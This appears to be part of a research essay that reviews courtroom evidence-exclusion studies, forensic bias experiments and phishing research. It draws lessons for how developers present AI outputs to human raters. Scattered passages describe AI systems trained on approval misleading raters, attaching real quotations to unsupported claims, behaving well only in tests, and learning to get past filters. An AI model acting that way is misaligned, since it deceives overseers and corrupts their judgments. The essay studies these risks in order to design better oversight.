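Individual experiments disagree more than the combined result suggests. Wistrich and colleagues list studies in which instructions worked completely, worked partly, did nothing, or made jurors rely on the evidence even more. In one experiment a legal explanation made jurors less likely to comply. Discussion among jurors helped in some studies and did harm in others. The review concludes that people are better at ignoring information under four conditions:

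- They can reach a sound decision without it.
- It isn't vivid or emotional.
- They aren't busy with some other demanding mental task.
- Something has cast doubt on its credibility, which matters most.

Later work supports the point about vividness. In the two experiments in *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (2009), mock jurors ignored excluded evidence when it was unremarkable, but unusual evidence pushed them towards conviction even after the judge had excluded it.

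In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, the legal scholar David Sklansky (2013) argues that lawyers have become too pessimistic about instructions, which probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than in others. He adds that the belief that they are useless has done harm by discouraging courts from finding out when they fail and how to improve them. *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, which comes from a brief arguing that a court should cut the detective's remarks from the recording, quotes Sklansky's sentence that instructions "do not work" in support, but that sentence describes the conventional wisdom, which Sklansky rejects on the next page.

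*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) tested four additions to the usual instruction to disregard evidence: making jurors suspicious of the evidence, giving them a substantive reason to disregard it, having them commit to doing so, and having them write advice for future jurors. The four worked best together. In a second experiment with a hypothetical murder trial, jurors who received all four convicted significantly less often than those in the comparison groups. But fewer convictions aren't necessarily better, because the aim is for jurors to convict as often as people who never heard the evidence. Some earlier studies found that jurors who tried to correct for the evidence overcorrected.

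### Whether judges do better

Judges have more training than jurors and more practice at disregarding inadmissible evidence. To test whether this helps, Wistrich and colleagues asked 265 judges at five conferences to decide cases from short descriptions. Some judges read only the admissible evidence. Others also read information they were not supposed to use, and in most of the cases they first had to rule on whether it was admissible.

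In one case, a consultant named Jones sued a film studio, saying it had promised him over breakfast that he would get a producer's credit. A waitress thought she had heard the credit being discussed, and the studio's owner was in a coma. Of the judges who read only this, 55.6% ruled for Jones. The others also read the transcript of a tape on which Jones told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Two-thirds of these judges ruled that the conversation was privileged, which meant they had to disregard it. Only 29.2% of the judges who made that ruling decided the case for Jones.

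That comparison isn't quite fair, because the judges who excluded the tape had selected themselves. Of all 36 judges who read the transcript, however they ruled on it, 10 (28%) decided for Jones. Excluding the tape made almost no visible difference to how judges decided the case, although the groups were small. Some judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case, and one drew a box for that answer and ticked it.

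In another case, a teacher had lost his right arm after being hit by a delivery truck, and the judge had to set damages for pain and suffering. Some judges read that the teacher's lawyer had asked for a particular sum during failed settlement talks, along with a reminder that such talks are inadmissible as evidence. Their awards still moved towards the lawyer's figure. This is the anchoring effect, which also keeps people close to an AI system's first answer.

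| What judges weren't supposed to use | What they decided | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| The privileged tape | Ruled for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| An alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
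| A plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun that a car search had turned up | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| A confession obtained after the suspect had asked for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

Where judges had to rule on the information first, the last column covers only those who refused to use it. The effect of the old convictions was only marginally significant.

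The average awards exaggerate what a typical judge did. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million with the high one. The two groups that heard no figure read almost identical cases, yet their averages were nearly $600,000 apart, so a few very large awards probably skewed the averages.

The last two rows of the table show where judges succeeded in disregarding what they knew. Judges who knew that a search had found methamphetamine and a murder weapon were hardly more likely to approve it than judges who were asked for a warrant before the search. In the other case, the suspect's written confession contained details that the police had not told him, but judges who read the confession and excluded it convicted about as rarely as judges who never read it.

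Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have simple habits for deciding whether a search was justified, such as distrusting an officer who merely claims to have smelled drugs. The confession may have influenced judges, but they may have compensated by requiring stronger evidence to convict. These explanations are guesses, and the experiments were too small to rule out moderate effects. If knowing the result of the search raised approval by 20 percentage points, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting it. It is also much easier to acquit a guilty person in an experiment than in a courtroom.

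Judges may also have been able to ignore the information but chosen not to. A judge who has heard Jones admit that he never asked for the credit may think it unjust to let him win. Wistrich and colleagues find this less likely than an unconscious influence. For anyone designing an oversight procedure, the result is much the same, because the forbidden information affects the verdict either way.

The paper recommends that a judge who has run the settlement talks let another judge try the case, and that judges who have learned too much consider withdrawing even if they don't feel influenced. This supports hiding an AI system's persuasive explanation more than it supports showing it with a warning, but it doesn't establish which explanations are worth hiding.

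### What jurors imagine instead

Hiding a fact doesn't stop people from thinking about it. In *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (1992), Shari Diamond and Jonathan Casper used a mock price-fixing trial to study what they called blindfolding. US law triples the damages a jury awards in such cases, but courts normally don't tell jurors this because they worry that jurors who knew would award less to offset the tripling.

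Blindfolding is likely to work in that case because most jurors haven't heard of tripling and so don't wonder about it. But nearly everyone knows that drivers have insurance, which courts generally don't let lawyers use to argue that a driver was at fault. Diamond and Neil Vidmar analysed recordings of real juries in Arizona for *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) and found that jurors brought up insurance in 85% of 40 cases. With no information from the court, they could only guess who was insured and for how much.

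Letting jurors hear evidence and then telling them to disregard it can be worse than either withholding it or letting them use it. In an experiment that Dale Broeder reported in 1959, mock juries awarded an injured person an average of $33,000 when the driver had no insurance and $37,000 when they learned that the driver was insured. When the judge told them to disregard the insurance, the average was $46,000. Some later studies have found the same effect, and others have not.

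Raters fill gaps in the same way. The rater in the CUDA example, for instance, had to guess what an omission from the log meant. A developer who hides something raters expect to see could at least tell them what is missing and why. If raters know that nobody sees the agent's private reasoning, they have less reason to draw conclusions from its absence in a particular case.

### Hiding a witness's face

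Courts put a lot of trust in seeing witnesses testify. Judges in the United States, Britain and Canada have ruled that women could not testify in a niqab, a veil that covers the face except for the eyes, partly because they thought people needed to see a face to detect lies. But people are generally poor at detecting lies, with an average accuracy of 54% in a 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, when guessing would give 50%.

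Amy-May Leach and colleagues tested the judges' assumption in *Less Is More? Detecting Lies in Veiled Witnesses* (2016). Women lied or told the truth about an event while wearing a niqab, a hijab (which covers the hair and neck but not the face) or no veil. In the first study, 232 people in Canada judged whether the women were lying more accurately when the women were veiled. The second study, with 291 people in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands, partly repeated the result.

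This is one of the few experiments in which people judged better after researchers only took something away. Part of the reason may be that facial expressions are poor clues to lying, and hiding them made people listen to what the witness said, but that doesn't explain why the hijab, which leaves the face visible, also helped. The veils may have changed how people approached the task in some other way, so the experiment is better evidence against the courts' assumption than for any particular explanation of the improvement.

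Hiding a witness's face also leaves all the testimony in place. The closest equivalent for raters would be to remove an AI system's confident tone and keep its factual claims and quotations. The experiment does not support hiding the documents that would show whether a witness was lying.

### Bentham's objection

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked nearly all of these exclusions in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). Courts in his day did not even let people testify in their own lawsuits, because they had a reason to lie. Bentham thought this absurd. The motive is obvious and a court can take it into account, but a court that refuses to listen loses whatever truth the witness would have told. He would have excluded evidence mainly when the delay, expense and trouble of hearing it outweighed its value.

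The objection is close to Good's theorem, and the usual reply is again that real people can't always weigh evidence properly. The experiments on jurors and judges support that reply, but less strongly than many lawyers assume. Steblay and colleagues found that excluded evidence influenced jurors, but did not show that they gave it too much weight. The tape of Jones and his lawyer moved judges towards what was probably the right answer. Justifying exclusion on grounds of accuracy would require showing that people who hear the evidence reach the wrong verdict more often than people who don't, but mock trials rarely have a known right verdict.

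Dale Nance argued in *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988) that many exclusions make lawyers produce better evidence, a reply that doesn't depend on jurors' weaknesses. If a court won't accept a report of what a witness said, the lawyer has to bring the witness, whom the other side can question. Debate judges who trust only verified quotations put similar pressure on debaters. The argument works only if better evidence exists and the party can get it. Otherwise, the court loses the weaker evidence without getting anything better.

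In *Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?* (2010), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that courts shouldn't automatically exclude evidence for falling short of scientific standards. A lie-detection test that no scientist would publish might still raise a reasonable doubt about someone's guilt, and excluding it could send an innocent person to prison. The right standard depends on what the evidence is for and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

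But Schauer also defended firm rules of exclusion in *In Defense of Rule-Based Evidence Law* (2008). A rule that excludes a whole category of evidence will sometimes exclude good evidence. Deciding case by case avoids those mistakes only if people can recognise the exceptions, and the people most impressed by a misleading piece of evidence are likely to think it is an exception. Judges can make this mistake too, so Schauer didn't think abolishing juries would make the rules unnecessary. Similarly, a rater who decided each time whether to read the AI's explanation would presumably admit the most persuasive explanations most often.

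### Evidence that AI produces

US courts have recently had to consider how these rules should apply to the output of AI systems. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. Cross-examination is the law's usual way to test doubtful statements, but nobody can cross-examine a program, so the committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply. Rule 702 would require a reliable method if a human expert had compared the faces, but it isn't clear that any rule requires one when there is no expert witness.

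In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would apply Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of basic scientific instruments. The public comments were mixed. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and a few thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that people were already using such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

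On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to move the rule forward and rewrote it instead. The new draft has three main changes:

- It applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of anything generated by a machine.
- It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof.
- The party using the evidence has to give the other side reasonable notice.

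Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for at least three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs the rule. For the symposium, the litigation group LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged the committee to consider whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine, even if the evidence meets the standard for admission. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project, partly because they can't agree on how to define AI.

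Draft Rule 707 is a useful model because it would have a judge check whether a system works reliably on the kind of task at hand before the jury hears what it concluded. Raters usually see an AI assistant's verdict with no such check, or with a confidence score from the assistant itself. A developer could measure how often an assistant's verdicts are right on each type of question, and show them to raters only where it does well. That wouldn't be enough for an assistant that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, but the developer would be using evidence to decide when to show verdicts, instead of making one general decision to show or hide them.

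The committee has also tried to tighten an existing exclusion. It found that many courts were misapplying the rule on past convictions by letting prosecutors challenge a defendant's honesty with earlier crimes that were similar to the one on trial or likely to inflame the jury. In May 2026 it voted 7 to 2 for a stricter test, with the Department of Justice in favour. Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag* reports that the department has since withdrawn its support. What jurors see is partly decided by a contest between people who stand to gain or lose from it, and a company that chooses what its own raters see also has interests at stake.

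### Fingerprint examiners and the wrong kind of context

Forensic examiners are more like raters than jurors are, because they make the same kind of judgment many times and usually have the material in front of them. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print. The examiner may also know things that don't change the ridges on the prints, such as that the suspect has confessed or that a detective is sure of the result.

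In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested whether such knowledge matters. They found five experienced examiners who had each declared a pair of prints a match about five years earlier. Without revealing this, they showed each examiner the same pair again and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 train bombings in Madrid. They also told the examiners to ignore this and look only at the prints. Three now said the prints didn't match, one said there wasn't enough information to decide, and only one repeated the original conclusion.

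The experiment was tiny and the suggestion unusually strong. In a second study that year, *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight pairs each from their own past cases. Half the pairs came with more ordinary context, such as a statement that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed their conclusions on 4 of the 24 pairs with context and 2 of the 24 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two studies show that experts don't always agree with themselves and that a strong suggestion can change their minds, but they are too small to show how often context causes mistakes in real cases.

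### Showing things in order

A laboratory could keep all of this context from examiners. But an examiner needs some information about the case, such as what surface a mark came from, and has to see the suspect's print eventually in order to compare it. Sequential unmasking deals with this by controlling the order in which examiners see things and having them record a judgment before each new step. Dan Krane and colleagues proposed it for DNA analysis in 2008. DNA from a crime scene is often degraded or comes from several people, so the analyst has to decide which faint signals are real. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may be inclined to accept the signals that fit it and dismiss the rest as noise. Under sequential unmasking, the analyst works as follows:

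1. Interpret the crime-scene sample and write down which signals are real.
2. Look at the profiles of people whose DNA would be there anyway, such as the victim.
3. Look at the suspect's profile and make the comparison.

Dror and colleagues extended the method to fingerprints and similar comparisons in 2015. Their version lets examiners revise their description of the mark after seeing the suspect's print, because the comparison can draw attention to something they had missed. But they must record each revision, and the method limits how much they may revise.

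The written record also helps when an examiner knows the result of a DNA test on the same print. Suppose the odds that a suspect left the print start out even, the DNA result is 100 times as likely if they did, and the pattern of ridges is 5 times as likely. If the two are independent, the odds should end up at 500 to 1, and an examiner who knows the DNA result might sensibly report being that sure. But if the court assumes the report reflects only the ridges and combines it with the DNA evidence, it counts the DNA twice and gets 50,000 to 1. With sequential unmasking, the court can see what the examiner concluded from the ridges before the examiner learned the DNA result.

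The method resembles asking people to decide before they see an AI system's advice. Both take longer, and people may become attached to their first answer. The method also requires someone who knows the whole case to decide what to reveal and when, and some laboratories give that job to a manager who does none of the comparisons. Wistrich and colleagues recommend the same division of work for judges.

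### When context helps

Medicine provides a strong argument against hiding context by default. Clement Loy and Les Irwig's *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (2004) reviewed 16 studies in which doctors read the same kinds of tests, such as X-rays, with and without information about the patient. Overall, the information made their readings more accurate, mainly because they missed less disease.

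A patient's history and a detective's opinion both affect how likely a conclusion is before anyone looks at the image. But a doctor can also learn from the history where to look. A radiologist who knows that a patient has pain in one wrist will examine that wrist more closely and may notice a faint fracture. The detective's confidence doesn't direct a fingerprint examiner to any particular ridge. The history also comes from someone who usually wants the right diagnosis, whereas an AI system trained on approval may be rewarded for directing a rater to the wrong place.

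Much of what raters see alongside an answer is more like the patient's history. Raters can use the user's original request, the policy that an agent had to follow and the files it was working with to work out what could have gone wrong. Hiding this material to keep raters neutral would probably make them miss errors, as hiding a patient's history would with X-rays. The model's statement that it has checked everything is more like the detective's confidence. An explanation can resemble either one, because naming the line of code where a mistake would matter most may help a rater find a fault or lead them away from one.

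Showing raters explanations of that kind later may work better than removing them. A rater could study the request, the answer and the source material, record a grade, then read the explanation and grade the answer again. The developer could compare the two grades on a sample of answers whose correctness it already knew, count how many grading mistakes the explanation had corrected and how many it had caused, and use those counts to choose which grade to train on.

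## What does phishing research show about people who judge from few cues?

In phishing, an attacker impersonates a person or company the reader trusts, usually to steal a password or money. Most phishing emails contain a link to a fake website. The reader often decides within seconds whether to click, and sees only what the mail program displays. Raters usually have more time, but they too may be reading something produced to win their approval, on a screen somebody else designed. Phishing experiments have an advantage over mock trials because the researchers know whether each email or website is real, and therefore which judgments are correct.

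### The facts that settle it

A reader can usually tell whether an email is phishing from who really sent it and where its link leads, but both are easy to miss. Many mail programs show the sender's name more prominently than the address. The sender can choose any name, and attackers can forge the address too. Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, describe an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which 72% of people responded to a phishing email that seemed to come from a friend, compared with 16% when it came from an unknown address.

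A link can display words such as "Start shopping" and lead anywhere. On a computer, readers can see the real address by resting the pointer on the link, but it normally appears in small type at the edge of the window. On a phone, they usually have to press and hold the link, which they may not know they can do.

The full address can also mislead people, because only the domain identifies whose site it is. The address www.ebay-members-security.com contains eBay's name, but anyone could have registered that domain. The domain is source material, while the page's logos, layout and wording are persuasive content. Dhamija and colleagues note that if an attacker copies a company's design perfectly, clumsy language may be one of the few remaining signs of a fake. AI can now write fluent messages for attackers, but fluent writing doesn't change which domain a link leads to.

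### Looking for fakes and missing them

Dhamija and colleagues told 22 people that some of the websites they would see were fake. The participants then judged 19 sites, 12 of them fake, and got an average of 11.6 right.

The most successful fake, a copy of the Bank of the West's site at www.bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w, fooled 20 of the 22 participants. Many liked the "cute" design, and two said that its animated bear would have taken a lot of effort to copy. Those who were fooled rated their confidence at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.0 for the two who weren't. Participants also mistook a real page for a fake: 77% rejected one from the broker E*Trade that had no graphics and an unfamiliar address.

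Five participants judged the sites only by what was on the page and got the five lowest scores. One man typed each address into a second window and compared the two sites. He got 18 right, the top score. His method worked because the attacker had no control over the second window.

Attackers can also imitate the signs that are supposed to expose them. A padlock in the browser's frame meant that the connection was encrypted, but some participants put more trust in a padlock on the page itself, which was just a picture. Six people clicked a security company's logo on the fake bank site and reached a genuine page where the company vouched for the real bank. An AI system can similarly attach a genuine quotation to a claim that the quotation doesn't support. Developers who mark quotations as verified, as in the debate experiments, should therefore put the marks where the AI system can't write.

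### When a cue disappears

Hiding a cue might make people more cautious if they noticed it was missing. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested this with 67 customers of one bank, who each carried out a series of tasks on the bank's website. During the last three tasks, the researchers gave increasingly obvious signs that the site might be fake. First they removed the indicators of an encrypted connection. Next they removed a picture that each customer had chosen, which the bank told customers to look for before entering a password. Finally they replaced the login page with a browser warning.

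| Sign that something was wrong | People using their own accounts who entered the password | Everyone who entered the password |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of encryption | 27 of 27 | 63 of 63 |
| Chosen picture missing | 23 of 25 | 58 of 60 |
| Full-page browser warning | 8 of 22 | 30 of 57 |

The totals fall because the researchers left out people whose behaviour they couldn't confirm. Participants saw the signs in a fixed order, so the first two may have made some people more suspicious before they saw the warning.

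Instead of the picture, customers saw a notice that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" feature. The notice misspelled "maintenance". Some people might have stopped without an explanation, but the researchers didn't test that. A developer who tells raters why something is missing should make sure the AI system can't produce a similar notice.

Almost none of these customers acted on the missing picture, so people don't reliably become more careful when a cue disappears. Jurors do wonder about a driver's insurance even when nobody mentions it, but a rater who has never seen an agent's full log may not think to ask what it contained.

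### Making the address easier to see

Browser makers tried to draw attention to the domain by printing it in black and the rest of the address in grey. In *Does Domain Highlighting Help People Identify Phishing Sites?*, Lin, Greenberg and colleagues (2011) showed 22 people 16 pages, half of them fake. People first judged the pages however they liked, and in a second round the researchers told them to look at the address bar.

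People rated 44% of the fake pages as safe, down from 57%, and correctly rated 34% as unsafe, up from 25%. They were unsure about the rest. Their ratings of real pages barely changed. These results don't show how much the highlighting helped, because every participant had it in both rounds. *Is Domain Highlighting Actually Helpful in Identifying Phishing Web Pages?* makes the same criticism of earlier work, which didn't separate the effect of highlighting from the effect of telling people to look. *Ineffectiveness of Domain Highlighting as a Tool to Help Users Identify Phishing* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger online test with 320 people and concludes that highlighting is ineffective in helping users identify phishing.

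Noticing something odd in the address often didn't stop people from trusting the page. Some of Lin and colleagues' participants saw the number 1 in "paypa1" and still trusted the page. Another thought the highlighted part of a bank's address looked strange, but rated the page as safe because they believed banks are secure. To spot a fake page, people need to know what the right domain looks like and give the domain more weight than the familiar logo.

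Hiding part of the address may work better than highlighting part of it. *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (Petelka, Zou and Schaub, 2019) cites work by Volkamer and colleagues that found people were significantly better at spotting phishing links when they saw only the domain. Attackers can fill the rest of an address with reassuring words. One Bank of the West customer, an expert in security, trusted a fake site partly because "BOW/index.html" at the end of its address matched his memory of the real one. Showing only the domain would have removed that reassurance, though he might still have missed the two v's in place of the w.

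This restriction seems to improve people's judgment. It removes text that an attacker can use to persuade them and keeps the part that settles the question.

### A warning beside the link

The position of a cue can matter as much as its content. Petelka and colleagues asked 701 online workers to check whether the links in ten emails worked, without telling them that the experiment was about phishing. Three of the emails contained a phishing link. The workers were in seven groups of about 100, and each group saw a different kind of warning or none.

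| Warning | Phishing links clicked |
|---|---|
| None | 76.67% |
| Banner at the top of the email | 44.00% |
| Beside the link, always visible | 33.65% |
| Beside the link, visible when the pointer is on it | 30.36% |
| Beside the link, always visible, original link disabled | 15.64% |
| Full-page browser warning after the click | 11.78% |
| Beside the link, visible when the pointer is on it, original link disabled | 8.67% |

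When the original link was disabled, people could continue only by clicking the real address inside the warning. The figure for the browser warning presumably counts people who continued past it. That warning may have looked especially effective because someone checking whether links work could stop there and report a problem.

People who got no warning clicked more than three-quarters of the phishing links, even though they could see the real address at the edge of the window. The warning banner also gave the real address. People who saw the banner kept the pointer on phishing links longer than people who saw warnings beside the link, but then clicked more of them. They apparently understood that something was wrong but not which link to avoid, or why.

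An earlier experiment also found that warnings work better when they interrupt people. According to a summary of *You've been warned* (Hong, Cranor and Egelman, 2008), 79% of participants heeded a browser warning that interrupted them. Only 13% closed the window after a warning that didn't interrupt them, which was no better than with no warning.

The 2019 experiment had no false alarms (warnings on safe links), so people could do well by obeying every warning without looking at the address. A later experiment with 1,320 people, reported in *Restricting the Link* by Petelka, Berens and colleagues, added a false alarm. It also tested a delay of two to five seconds before people could click.

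Groups with both the delay and the disabled link clicked 37.5% of the phishing links and 36.5% of the safe links that carried a warning. Each warning showed the link's real address, but people seem to have made little use of it. The false alarm always came after the three real warnings, so people may have been more cautious by then. Still, people who saw warnings clicked 41.0% of phishing links whose addresses were random letters, only slightly less than the 44.5% for addresses containing the company's name. One participant found westernunion-pay.com suspicious but added that "for all I know, that's their actual website".

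In the survey, 59% of participants said they had clicked because it felt safe to do so in a study, so the researchers think their click rates are higher than they would be in ordinary email. Comparisons between the groups should be more reliable than the rates themselves, and they suggest that a well-placed warning can make people more cautious without making them better at telling real from fake. A rater affected in this way would reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

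### A few seconds' pause

Phishing emails often try to rush people with threats or deadlines, while the delay in the 2025 experiment slowed them down. People whose warnings included a delay clicked 42.2% of phishing links, compared with 50.5% for those whose warnings had none. They also kept the pointer on each phishing link slightly longer (about 2.1 seconds instead of 1.8). The length of the delay made no significant difference in the main analysis, although there was weak evidence in a further analysis that five seconds might work better.

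This is evidence for a minimum time before a decision, whereas raters usually face a maximum. A short pause may interrupt a habit, but it isn't long enough to read a 5,000-token story or a long program.

### Training the reader

Organisations also send their employees fake phishing emails and give a lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The researchers randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent them about one fake email a month for eight months. Employees who clicked got a different kind of lesson in each of four groups, and saw only an error page in the fifth.

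On average, employees in the groups with lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the groups without lessons. The choice of email affected clicking far more, as four of the ten emails show.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no lessons | Clicked, groups with lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.62% | 1.52% to 2.41% |
| Login account | 3.44% | 0.97% to 1.27% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 16.37% to 20.07% |
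| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 29.85% to 31.99% |

An attacker who tries several approaches will soon learn to write about vacations instead of passwords. Reinforcement learning can similarly find whatever works on raters. So a lesson that protects people from most kinds of message may be of little use if the adversary can switch to the kind that still works.

By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, so the clicks didn't come only from a small careless group. If all employees had been equally likely to click, at the overall rate of about 13% per email, about two-thirds would have clicked at least once. The actual figure was lower because some employees were more careful than others.

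The lessons did so little partly because only people who clicked received one. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. Employees who completed more of the fixed-text lessons were more likely to click later. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click, but people who finish an interactive lesson may be more careful anyway. The mandatory annual security course had no visible benefit either. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

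An earlier experiment had an even worse result. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees of a large organisation for 15 months (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2021). According to Ho and colleagues, people who received lessons clicked significantly more often than people who received none. In a smaller study, Lain and colleagues later found that lessons helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for clicking again. The main benefit may have been the reminder that phishing exists. Raters already know they are looking for mistakes, so they would gain less from such a reminder.

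### Keeping the message out

The most effective protection in the hospital experiment was an email filter that blocked the fake messages by accident. The researchers had to set Microsoft's filter to let their messages through, but for one group in each of two months they got the settings wrong, and the filter quarantined nearly all of that group's messages. Hardly anyone in those groups could have clicked, whatever their training, so the researchers excluded the data. Real attackers design their messages to get past filters, so a filter won't always work this well.

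According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and its filter blocks half of them. Even if the filter caught 99.9% of malicious messages, about 15,000 could still get through each month. Making the filter stricter would block more legitimate mail. Petelka and colleagues cite an estimate that one email in 2,000 is phishing. They also cite a detector that, at best, wrongly flagged 1.35% of legitimate items. At those rates, a million emails would produce about 13,500 false alarms and at most 500 correct detections. Mail programs therefore deliver many doubtful messages with a warning and leave the decision to the reader.

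Filtering protects people because it removes the whole message, including the link, so there is nothing to persuade them and no decision to get wrong. Removing cues from a message that still arrives puts them at more risk, because they have to make the same decision with less information. None of these experiments removed the address completely, but the five people in Dhamija and colleagues' study who never looked at it show what to expect. They had only the attacker's page to judge by, and they did worse than everyone else.

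A filter can also block a message before anyone reads it, unlike a judge, who has to hear evidence before excluding it. People can still help by reporting suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports detected phishing campaigns quickly, with little extra work for the organisation, and that employees kept reporting over time. A few alert readers can therefore protect everyone else, as long as they can see the cues that a message is phishing.

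### How raters differ

Raters are paid to look for errors, which should give them an advantage over most people reading email, who are trying to do something else. But the participants in Dhamija and colleagues' experiment were looking for fakes too. In Schechter and colleagues' study, 12 of 17 participants who were told that the person they were playing cared about security still entered a password after the full-page warning, compared with 10 of 18 who weren't told this. *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images* reports that neither higher pay nor reminders about security changed how well security images worked, at least at the levels tested.

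Having something to lose may matter more. In the bank experiment, people using their own accounts behaved significantly more safely than those playing a role with a made-up account. Raters are more like the role-players, since they seldom suffer for accepting a wrong answer.

Raters also rarely have anything as simple as a domain to check. Someone who knows a bank's real web address can quickly compare it with the one on the screen. But an AI system's research report may depend on dozens of sources, none of which shows on its own whether the conclusion is right. When one fact is decisive, such as a failed test in an agent's log, the experiments with warnings suggest showing it beside the claim it contradicts, so the rater doesn't have to look for it.

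A reader who is unsure about an email can delete it or phone the bank, but a rater normally has to give a verdict. A developer also cannot protect raters by filtering out suspicious answers before anyone rates them, because those answers would never get the low scores that discourage a model from producing more. The developer could have the filter give the low scores, but the filter would then be the rater, and the model would learn to get past it.
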